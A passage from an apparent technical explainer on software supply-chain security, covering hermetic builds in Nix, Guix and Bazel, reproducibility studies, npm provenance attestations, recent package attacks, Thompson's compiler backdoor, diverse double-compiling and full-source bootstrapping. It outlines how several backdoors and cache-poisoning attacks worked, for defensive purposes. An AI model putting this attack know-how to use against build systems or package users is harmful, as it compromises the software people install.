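  src = fetchFromGitHub {
    owner = "example";
    repo = "tides";
    tag = "v1.4";
    hash = "sha256-Qm3x...";
  };
  buildInputs = [ ncurses ];
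}
```

The recipe's inputs are the source code, the ncurses library, and `stdenv`, which supplies a compiler and the usual tools. Nix turns the recipe into a derivation, a file that lists the build command and the exact location of every input. Nix then hashes this information to get the location of the result, such as `/nix/store/4kzq...-tides-1.4`. A different compiler option or version of ncurses gives a different location.

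Nix can therefore determine where the result belongs before it builds anything (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*). It looks for that location in a binary cache, a server that stores prebuilt packages, and downloads the package if it is there. Otherwise, Nix runs the build in a sandbox that contains the declared inputs and a working folder but has no home folder or network access.

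The hash in the location covers only the inputs, so if a build isn't reproducible, two machines can hold different bytes at the same location. A user who downloads from the cache also has to trust whoever holds its signing key.

Nix makes one exception to the ban on network access. A step that downloads source code may use the network if the recipe gives the hash of the result in advance. The step can contact any server, but Nix accepts only a file with that hash.

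The location of such a download depends on its name and hash, not its web address. So if a developer changes the tag above to `v1.5` and forgets to change the hash, Nix can find the old download on disk and build the old source under the new version number.

### When a script fetches an undeclared file

Suppose that the Makefile for `tides` downloads a list of time zones during installation:

```
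install:
	curl -fsSL https://example.org/zones.csv -o zones.csv
	cp tides zones.csv $(out)/bin
```

This works on an ordinary machine. In the Nix sandbox, the build fails because the recipe doesn't include `curl`. If the developer adds `curl` to the inputs, the build fails again because `curl` can't find the server, and Nix adds nothing to its store. The developer has to declare `zones.csv` as a second download with its own hash, so a hidden dependency becomes a line in the recipe that a reviewer can read.

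The sandbox would also have defeated the install script that compromised axios users, because the script had to download its trojan. The script in the malicious `keyv` releases would have found no credentials to steal. But a malicious script can ignore a failed connection, as the line in Codecov's uploader did, and the build then finishes normally. The script can also alter the program being built without using the network, as in the xz attack.

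Nix's sandbox covers only builds. The command `nix develop` opens a shell with a project's tools and runs any commands that the recipe lists under `shellHook`. Those commands run outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions. An agent that opens this shell in a freshly cloned project is therefore running a stranger's code before building anything. On macOS, the sandbox is off by default, even for builds.

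### Guix and Bazel

Guix, the GNU project's package manager, uses the same model as Nix, with recipes written in the Scheme programming language. Its build service descends from Nix's and makes the same exception for downloads. The command `guix challenge` compares packages built on the user's machine with the copies that build servers offer, and lists those that differ.

Bazel, Google's build tool, splits a large project into many small steps, each with declared inputs and outputs. Its default sandbox is mainly a defence against forgotten declarations within the project:

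| Default on Linux | Nix and Guix | Bazel |
|---|---|---|
| Files a build step can read | Declared inputs | Declared project files, plus most of the system's disk |
| Network | Only for downloads with a fixed hash | Available |
| C compiler | A declared input | Whichever one the machine has |

Two developers with different compilers can therefore get different programs from the same declared inputs. Bazel's documentation warns that if they share a cache, one may receive a result that the other's compiler produced, because Bazel doesn't track tools outside the project. A project can close these gaps by declaring a compiler as a download with a hash and turning off the network for build steps. The rules that fetch outside packages still run before the build, outside the sandbox.

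### Flaws in the build services

A sandbox's guarantee also depends on the program that enforces it. In March 2024 Nix's developers fixed a flaw in the exception for downloads (CVE-2024-27297). Download steps shared the whole machine's network environment, and Linux lets programs in the same network environment pass open files to each other. A malicious download step could therefore pass its output file to a cooperating program outside the sandbox. After Nix had checked the file's hash and recorded the file as final, that program could change the contents. Later builds would have used the altered file even though the recipe and its hash were correct. Guix needed the same fix.

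In June 2025 both projects fixed further flaws that let a local user take over the accounts that run builds and change the results of other people's builds. These attacks require a hostile program on the build machine. An agent that installs unreviewed packages there may bring one in, so the build service belongs on a separate machine from the agent.

### How many packages are reproducible

Malka and colleagues tested how often Nix builds produce identical bytes. They took 17 snapshots of Nixpkgs, Nix's main package collection, from 2017 to 2023, rebuilt 709,816 packages and compared the results with the copies in the official cache. More than 99% of the packages in each snapshot could still be built. The share that matched the cached copies ranged from 69% to 91% and rose over time, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020. In the newest snapshot, about 9.4% differed.

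Reproducibility varied widely by programming language. Perl packages were reproducible more than 98% of the time, while Haskell packages stayed at around 60%. Python fell to 6% in June 2020, because an update to pip changed how it compiled Python files, but reached 98% by 2023. A change to one tool can therefore make thousands of packages unreproducible even when their own code hasn't changed.

The researchers searched the files that differed for four common causes, which explained only 19.7% of the cases. Embedded dates affected 14.8% of these packages. Some contained the Linux kernel's version or a setting that depends on the number of processor cores, both of which are still accessible to a build inside Nix's sandbox. In 93 of 100 repairs they examined, the developer didn't mention reproducibility, and most of the repairs were routine updates.

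The study took each package's tools and libraries from the official cache when rebuilding it, so it tested each build separately. It doesn't show that someone could rebuild the whole collection from source and get the same bytes throughout. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2024) had already rebuilt 99.94% of the packages in a six-year-old snapshot, but it didn't compare the bytes, so it doesn't show that old packages rebuild identically.

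The Linux distribution Debian has higher figures. Levsen (2026), *reproduce.debian.net*, is a talk by a developer who has worked on the problem since 2014. It reports that 97.2% of the packages compiled for ordinary PCs in Debian's next release were identical when rebuilt, as were 98.3% of those that work on any processor. For the current release the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%. These come from a service that repeats Debian's own build process as closely as it can. A second service, run by the Reproducible Builds project, varies the conditions on purpose to find causes of differences. The project lists 95.4% of the next release's packages as reproducible on PCs.

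Since May, Debian's software has blocked new packages from the next release if they can't be reproduced, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Maintainers can request exceptions (Debian, 2026), and the release team's list of overrides shows that Debian granted one in the autumn, for a single version of a tool called bpftune on one type of processor.

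### What a second builder adds

Reproducibility becomes useful when independent people rebuild the same package and compare hashes. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one builder, and that the three builders' security is independent. The chance of compromising all three is

0.01³ = 0.000001

or one in a million. The real chance is higher, because the builders share a great deal. They may use the same build software, with the same flaws, and the same compiler, a dependence that Guix reduces by building its compilers from a tiny seed.

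Above all, the builders share the source code. If it is malicious, every builder produces the same malicious program, and the hashes match. Anyone who rebuilt xz from its signed release archive would have rebuilt the backdoor. Levsen describes the project's goal as letting people confirm that a program came from the sources they wanted, and warns that insecure software remains insecure even when it is rebuilt faithfully.

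Few users can benefit from rebuilders yet. Malka and colleagues wrote that package managers would need signed results from several builders and a way to compare them before installing a package, and that with few exceptions neither existed. Debian users can at least run a tool that lists which of their installed packages nobody has reproduced. On the machine in Levsen's example, it listed 60 of 2,268.

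### What a provenance attestation states

Most people download finished packages without repeating the build. A provenance attestation gives them a signed statement of the source and build process that produced a file. On npm, attestations usually come with trusted publishing, which GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) introduced as a way for users to verify where and how a package was built.

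A package's maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish it. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing permission that expires within minutes. The workflow can use the same identity to sign the attestation. The maintainer no longer needs a long-lived password that a worm could steal.

The attestation identifies the build service, the repository, the workflow and the branch the code came from. An attacker who uploads a package with a stolen npm token can't produce an attestation for the maintainer's repository, so a user who requires one will notice. But the user has to know which repository and branch to expect, because `npm audit signatures` can check that an attestation is genuine but not that it lists the right ones. An attestation also doesn't show whether the code is harmless.

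### Malicious releases with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files under 42 package names belonging to TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries. The attack used a worm, which then spread to more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that StepSecurity detected the attack with an automated package analyser.

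The attackers opened a pull request against TanStack's repository, which triggered a workflow that ran the proposed code with the repository's own privileges. This code put altered files in a cache that TanStack's release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files, and the attackers' code read the identity token from memory and published the packages without stealing TanStack's npm password. The attestations correctly recorded TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch.

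The SLSA standard ranks build services by level. Level 2, which npm's attestations meet, requires a hosted build service that signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build can't alter another's cache or reach the signing keys. Several news reports had credited the TanStack packages with level 3. The SLSA project argues that a real level 3 service would have stopped this attack, and the account of the cache supports this claim, though the project has an interest in defending its standard. It concedes that no rule about attestations helps once hostile code is running inside the trusted workflow, because the record then accurately describes a build the maintainers didn't intend.

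Both workflow runs that published the releases had ended in failure, so an alarm for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. An independent rebuild from TanStack's repository could also have exposed the releases, because it would not have used the poisoned cache and its output would have differed from the published packages. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache (GitHub, 2026).

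Three weeks after the TanStack attack, more than 30 packages from the software company Red Hat carried a worm that stole credentials. According to *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), a report for the security company BoostSecurity, the attackers used a maintainer's account to add a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches. npm accepted the packages because it checked the workflow's file name but not the branch. The attestations were valid here too, but they recorded the short-lived branch, so anyone who required the main branch would have rejected them.

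Valid attestations on malware are no longer rare. The attackers behind AsyncAPI's malicious releases in July also used the project's own release process, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another such package in September.

### Trust tied to a name

In October 2026 the security company Bloom disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing that had exposed more than 1,500 npm packages to takeover. npm recorded the permitted repository by its name, such as `example/tides`, and didn't check the permanent number that GitHub gives every repository and includes in the identity token (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

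If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become free. Anybody could then create a repository with that name, add a workflow file with the expected file name, and publish new versions of the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the original repository must never have published the package through this route, because npm records the repository's number after the first successful publication.

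Bloom's researchers carried out the whole attack on their own package, which then had a valid attestation for the attacker's repository. That repository has the maintainer's old name, so a user who compares the attestation with an outdated link on the package's page would see a match and could detect the attacker only by checking the number.

The exposed packages had more than 10 million downloads in total, or a few hundred a month each. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Bloom reported it on 6 June, and GitHub announced the fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless the maintainer publishes with it within 48 hours, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub hasn't explained whether this also applies to configurations used to publish before the change.

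The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* recommends that small teams with security-critical libraries publish from their own computers with strong login protection, because a build service has more hidden parts. But in the axios case, the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer. With GitHub's staged publishing, available since May, a workflow uploads the release and npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have interrupted the TanStack attack, but each project has to turn it on, and the maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong.

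### The cost for an agent

A hermetic build adds work each time the list of packages changes, and agents change it often. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's measurements from dozens of organisations. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells protection against risky installs, but we don't have a better count.

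Building packages from source takes computing time, among other things, and published figures give an upper limit for it. The builds in the large Nix study took 14,296 hours, or about 73 seconds each. In the sample by He and colleagues, popular npm packages brought in 66 others on average. At 73 seconds per build, an agent that built all 67 packages from source for each of 350 installs a month would use about 470 hours of computing time. The real figure should be far lower, because most npm packages need no compilation, the same dependencies recur, and Nix builds each one only once.

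Repairs probably matter more. If an agent adds *N* packages a month, each addition costs *a* extra minutes, and a share *s* of them needs a repair that takes *m* minutes, then the extra time is

C = N(a + s × m)

Suppose updating a hash and rebuilding takes 2 minutes, but 5% of packages need half an hour, for example because their install scripts download a program that the recipe must declare. These figures are guesses. A developer's machine with 350 installs a month would then use about 20 hours of agent time on this work, and a typical machine about 4.

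Most of these installs are experiments that the agent soon abandons, so they don't all need a hermetic build. An agent can try packages in a disposable container that holds no secrets, then put only the final list into the recipe. With 20 recipe changes a month, the estimate falls to 70 minutes. The agent's account should not be a trusted user in Nix, since trusted users can turn the sandbox off.

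Adding a new hash is the step that most needs watching. When a recipe contains the wrong hash, Nix stops and prints the hash of the file it received, and developers commonly copy that value into the recipe. An agent will do the same in seconds. The build then passes, and the recipe now pins whatever file the server sent. A harness can avoid this by taking hashes from a reviewed lockfile and holding back any other hash change until someone has looked at the new file.

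## How can source code be trusted if the compiler may be compromised?

Reading a program's source isn't enough to be sure what the finished program does, because a compiler produces the program from the source. The compiler is itself a program built by an earlier compiler, and the agent or developer using it has usually downloaded it as a ready-made binary. If someone has tampered with the compiler, even a hermetic build from clean source can produce a malicious program. Everyone who repeats the build with the same compiler will get the same malicious bytes.

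Karger and Schell described the problem in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system. It became famous ten years later, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave his Turing Award lecture. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains the attack in three steps.

### A program that prints itself

Thompson began with a student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. This Python program does it:

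```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is a template for the whole program. The last line inserts the string into itself at `%r` and prints the result. Thompson's C version also stored a copy of the program's body and printed it twice, once as data and once as code.

Two properties of self-reproducing programs matter for the attack. They are easy for another program to write, and they can carry any amount of extra code, which they reproduce along with themselves.

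### A compiler that learns

The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its developers want it to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so they first write the number:

```
if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

They compile this and install the result as the new official compiler. Then they can replace the number with the symbol:

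```
if (c == 'v') return '\v';
```

The new compiler accepts this line because its binary already translates `\v` to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

### A backdoor that disappears from the source

Thompson then used the same method to hide a backdoor. He added two rules to the compiler, which in outline look like this:

```
compile(source):
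    if source is the login program:  add a secret password
    if source is the C compiler:     add both of these rules
    translate source as usual
```

The first rule lets Thompson log in to any machine whose login program came from this compiler. The second uses the self-reproducing program to copy both rules into every new compiler.

Thompson compiled this source once, installed the binary, and deleted the two rules from the source. Anyone who then compiles the clean source with the installed binary gets another compiler with both rules in it. Reading the source of the login program and the compiler doesn't reveal the tampering, and recompiling them with that binary doesn't remove it.

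Many compilers have a self-test, in which the compiler compiles its own source, the result compiles the source again, and the developers check that the two outputs are identical. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor passes because it inserts the backdoor each time it compiles its own source. Inspecting the machine code is also unreliable. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays a program's machine code, to hide the backdoor.

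Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected it. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes by thaliaarchi based on online comments, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because a bug in the backdoor kept lengthening a piece of text. If this is right, a mistake by the attacker exposed the backdoor, as with LiteLLM.

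### Infected compilers in practice

The known attacks on compilers have been simpler than Thompson's. The Win32.Induc virus, discovered in 2009, infected installations of the compiler for Delphi, a programming language. Every program compiled with an infected installation carried the virus. In *Ken Thompson*, jpluimers (2016) counts this as a real case of what Thompson described. But the virus spread through the programs the compiler produced and didn't need the compiler to compile itself. Delphi's developers still had a clean version of the compiler to offer.

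In 2015, developers in China downloaded copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, from file-sharing services. Somebody had altered the copies so that they added malicious code, later named XcodeGhost, to the apps they built. Apple's own copy was clean, so developers could fix their apps by downloading Xcode from Apple and rebuilding them.

The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, used a program that waited for the compiler to start and then replaced one of the source files. They did not change the compiler itself. A rebuild from the company's repository on a clean machine would have produced a different program from the one SolarWinds shipped.

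In Thompson's attack, the official compiler is infected but its official source is clean, and rebuilding the compiler from that source with the infected version produces another infected compiler. Detecting the attack therefore requires something from outside the chain of compilers.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the suspect one. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short posting in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out, proved that it works and tested it. It involves four things:

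- *A*, the binary of the suspect compiler;
- *s_A*, the source from which *A* supposedly came;
- *s_P*, the source of *A*'s parent, the compiler that supposedly produced *A*;
- *T*, a trusted compiler from a different origin.

The parent is often an earlier version of the same compiler. If a compiler's developers use it to compile its own source before release, *s_P* and *s_A* are the same. The check has three steps:

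```
X = compile s_P with T
Y = compile s_A with X
compare Y with A, bit by bit
```

*X* and the real parent contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But both are translations of *s_P*, so they should behave the same way. For example, two C compilers will translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different machine code, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is a compiled version of *s_A*. The real parent produced *A* and *X* produced *Y*, so *A* and *Y* should be identical.

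If *A* contains a backdoor that is not in the source, *Y* will lack it and the comparison will fail, unless *T* inserts the same backdoor. The method depends on these assumptions:

- *T* translates *s_P* correctly and doesn't add the same backdoor. It can be slow, and it can even be malicious in ways that don't affect this test.
- The tester has the exact sources and build settings of both the parent and the suspect compiler.
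- The compiler that *s_P* describes is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.
- The machine that runs the test, and the tools that copy and compare the files, are honest.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that if *Y* and *A* match, *A* corresponds to its source, and that if nobody has tampered with *A*, the two will match. Only the second proof needs determinism, so a compiler that varies its output can cause a false alarm but not a false pass.

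Using *T* for everything instead would make it the new target, and it might be too slow or limited for daily work. When *T* is used only as a check, it has to compile just one program. To pass the test, an attacker must also put a matching backdoor in *T*, without knowing which compiler the defender will choose. The defender can also repeat the test with other compilers.

### Wheeler's experiments

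Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, as the trusted compiler. The binaries didn't match, and he traced the difference to two bugs in tcc. One made it choose longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. The other left two unused bytes in some stored numbers, and the values of those bytes varied from build to build. After he changed tcc's source to avoid both bugs, the binaries were identical.

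He then tested two Lisp compilers written by the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one with a Thompson-style backdoor. Both passed the self-test and produced the same code for a factorial function. But when they compiled a small login program, the clean compiler produced code that returned "This is the CORRECT login", while the malicious one changed "CORRECT" to "INCORRECT".

Wheeler applied his method to the honest source, using a third Lisp system as the trusted compiler. The result was identical to the honest binary but not to the malicious one. The differences included code that compared the input with the login program, which a compiler does not need to do. In this test, the method exposed the backdoor without anyone compiling a login program.

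Wheeler's last test was on GCC itself, with Intel's C compiler as the trusted one. He used GCC 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler couldn't compile the newer versions he tried. He had to use the same folder names as in the original build, because GCC stores them in its binary. He also found that GCC's build process didn't recompile one of its libraries in the last stage, contrary to its documentation, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two compilers. After he corrected this, the binaries matched bit for bit.

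The GCC test shows that the method works on a large compiler, but Wheeler had built the suspect binary himself for the test. An earlier attempt to check the GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, failed because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built the compiler. The GCC test also left out the assembler, the linker and the operating system.

### What a match shows

As with a reproducible build, a match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. Someone still has to review the source, including the parent compiler's source if it is different.

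An attacker can exploit gaps in that review. Suppose a team has checked version 1 of a compiler. The attacker adds Thompson's two rules to the source of version 2 and removes them in version 3. If the developers use version 2 to compile version 3, the new binary contains the backdoor, even though version 1 and the source of version 3 are clean. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack and recommends testing every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

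Few people test compilers with diverse double-compilation. Monperrus (2023), in *diverse double-compilation*, asked a mailing list whether anyone had a ready-to-use version of the method for GCC in a package build. Ecosyste.ms lists ddc4j, a bachelor's thesis project that applies the method to Java.

The need for a second compiler is an obstacle for languages that have only one, but that obstacle may be shrinking. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, writes that a language model generated a C compiler that handled correct programs very well and incorrect ones very badly. That weakness matters little here because the trusted compiler only has to translate one correct program, the suspect compiler's source code. A newly written compiler also makes the attack harder, because the attacker would have had to plan for it before it existed. But it would still have to handle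 the suspect compiler's source code, which for GCC is large and uses many special features.

### An attack through another tool

Programs other than compilers can also carry Thompson's attack. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it with `strip`, a tool that removes unneeded information from compiled programs.

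NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix, starts from about twenty prebuilt programs, including a compiler and `strip`. The build system uses these to compile newer versions of the same tools, then uses those to compile everything else. By default it runs `strip` on every program it builds. The researchers replaced the prebuilt `strip` with a copy that inserts a small piece of code into each program it processes. When the system built a new `strip` from clean source, the modified copy processed it and infected it too.

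The researchers then built a complete graphical installer for NixOS. Of its 3,791 programs that can run from the command line, 3,790 printed a harmless message showing that they carried the inserted code. The exception was Firefox, whose recipe turns off `strip`. Every package built successfully, and the distribution's tests for the installer found no faults. The final build tools no longer referred to the file that had started the infection.

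This attack is more robust than Thompson's because it doesn't have to recognise any program's source code, which changes over time. However, the attacker must replace one of the prebuilt programs, for example by breaking into the system that publishes them. The attack may also need adapting for other distributions, which may not run `strip` by default.

According to Malka and colleagues, diverse double-compiling would miss the attack because the tester would change the compiler but use the same infected `strip` on both sides of the comparison. Wheeler's proof still holds because it assumes that the rest of the build environment is uncompromised. He suggests running the test in a different environment or treating more tools as part of the compiler. A tester who took `strip` from an unrelated distribution should see a mismatch.

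### Building from a seed

The prebuilt programs are a weakness, and some projects have tried to remove them. These projects start from a seed, a binary small enough for a person to check byte by byte, and build everything else from source.

Guix uses this approach. Janneke (2023), in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, announced that its graph of more than 22,000 packages now started from a program of 357 bytes. The program, called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Its own source is a list of such pairs with comments, like this line:

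```
58    # POP_EAX    ; Get the number of arguments
```

The digits `58` stand for one byte, which is a single processor instruction. According to the GNU Guix manual, deleting the comments and converting the digits to bytes gives exactly the seed, so the binary and its source contain the same information. Anyone can do the conversion with an ordinary text tool or by hand.

The chain then continues through more capable tools, in simplified form:

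| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| hex0, hex1, hex2 | Turn increasingly convenient hexadecimal notations into programs |
| M0 | Translates simple assembly language |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C, and is written in it |
| GNU Mes | Runs programs in the language Scheme, including a C compiler |
| TinyCC | Compiles nearly all of C |
| GCC 2.95.3, then 4.9.4 | Compile the software from which the rest of Guix grows |

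A simple C compiler cannot build a current release of GCC, because GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8. The build therefore has to go through older versions of GCC first.

Other projects give smaller figures for the seed. The README of *stage0-posix*, the project behind the early tools in the table, gives 256 bytes. StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes a process that starts from 181 bytes and ends with modern compilers for languages such as Rust and Go. At least two StageX maintainers build each package on different hardware and sign it only if their hashes match.

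Wheeler's method also defends against Thompson's attack, although StageX calls building from source the only defence. Goerigk's malicious Lisp compiler rebuilt itself with a matching result, so StageX is also wrong to state that such a match rules out tampering. StageX's protection comes from its seed, which leaves no point at which an infected compiler could enter the build.

Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports that this year's Guix release can build the Zig and Mono compilers entirely from source and needs less prebuilt code than before.

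Somebody still has to review the sources in the chain, which include several old compilers.

### What remains below the seed

The build also uses binaries other than the seed. When Janneke wrote, Guix still ran its early build steps with a prebuilt interpreter of about 25 MiB, though this was a tenth the size of the binaries it had originally started from.

The builds also need an operating system, and a malicious kernel could alter any file as a compiler reads or writes it. According to the README of *stage0-posix*, that project's chain lacked only a kernel. The live-bootstrap project, which continues the chain up to GCC, added builder-hex0, a tiny kernel that Rick Masters and Gabor Stefanik worked on. Builder-hex0 also starts from hexadecimal source and can run the first steps without Linux, but it still relies on firmware, the software that starts the computer. In GNU Guix's *IRC channel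 logs* (2026), Jeremiah Orians, who created stage0-posix, says that builder-hex0 uses only a handful of firmware functions and that two would be enough.

The processor sits below the firmware, and Thompson warned that a backdoor in its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler considers applying his method to chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. It might take an electron microscope, and small manufacturing defects could make chips that haven't been tampered with look different. Manufacturers also change layouts without telling even the chip's designers exactly how, so the tester may not know what a correct chip looks like.
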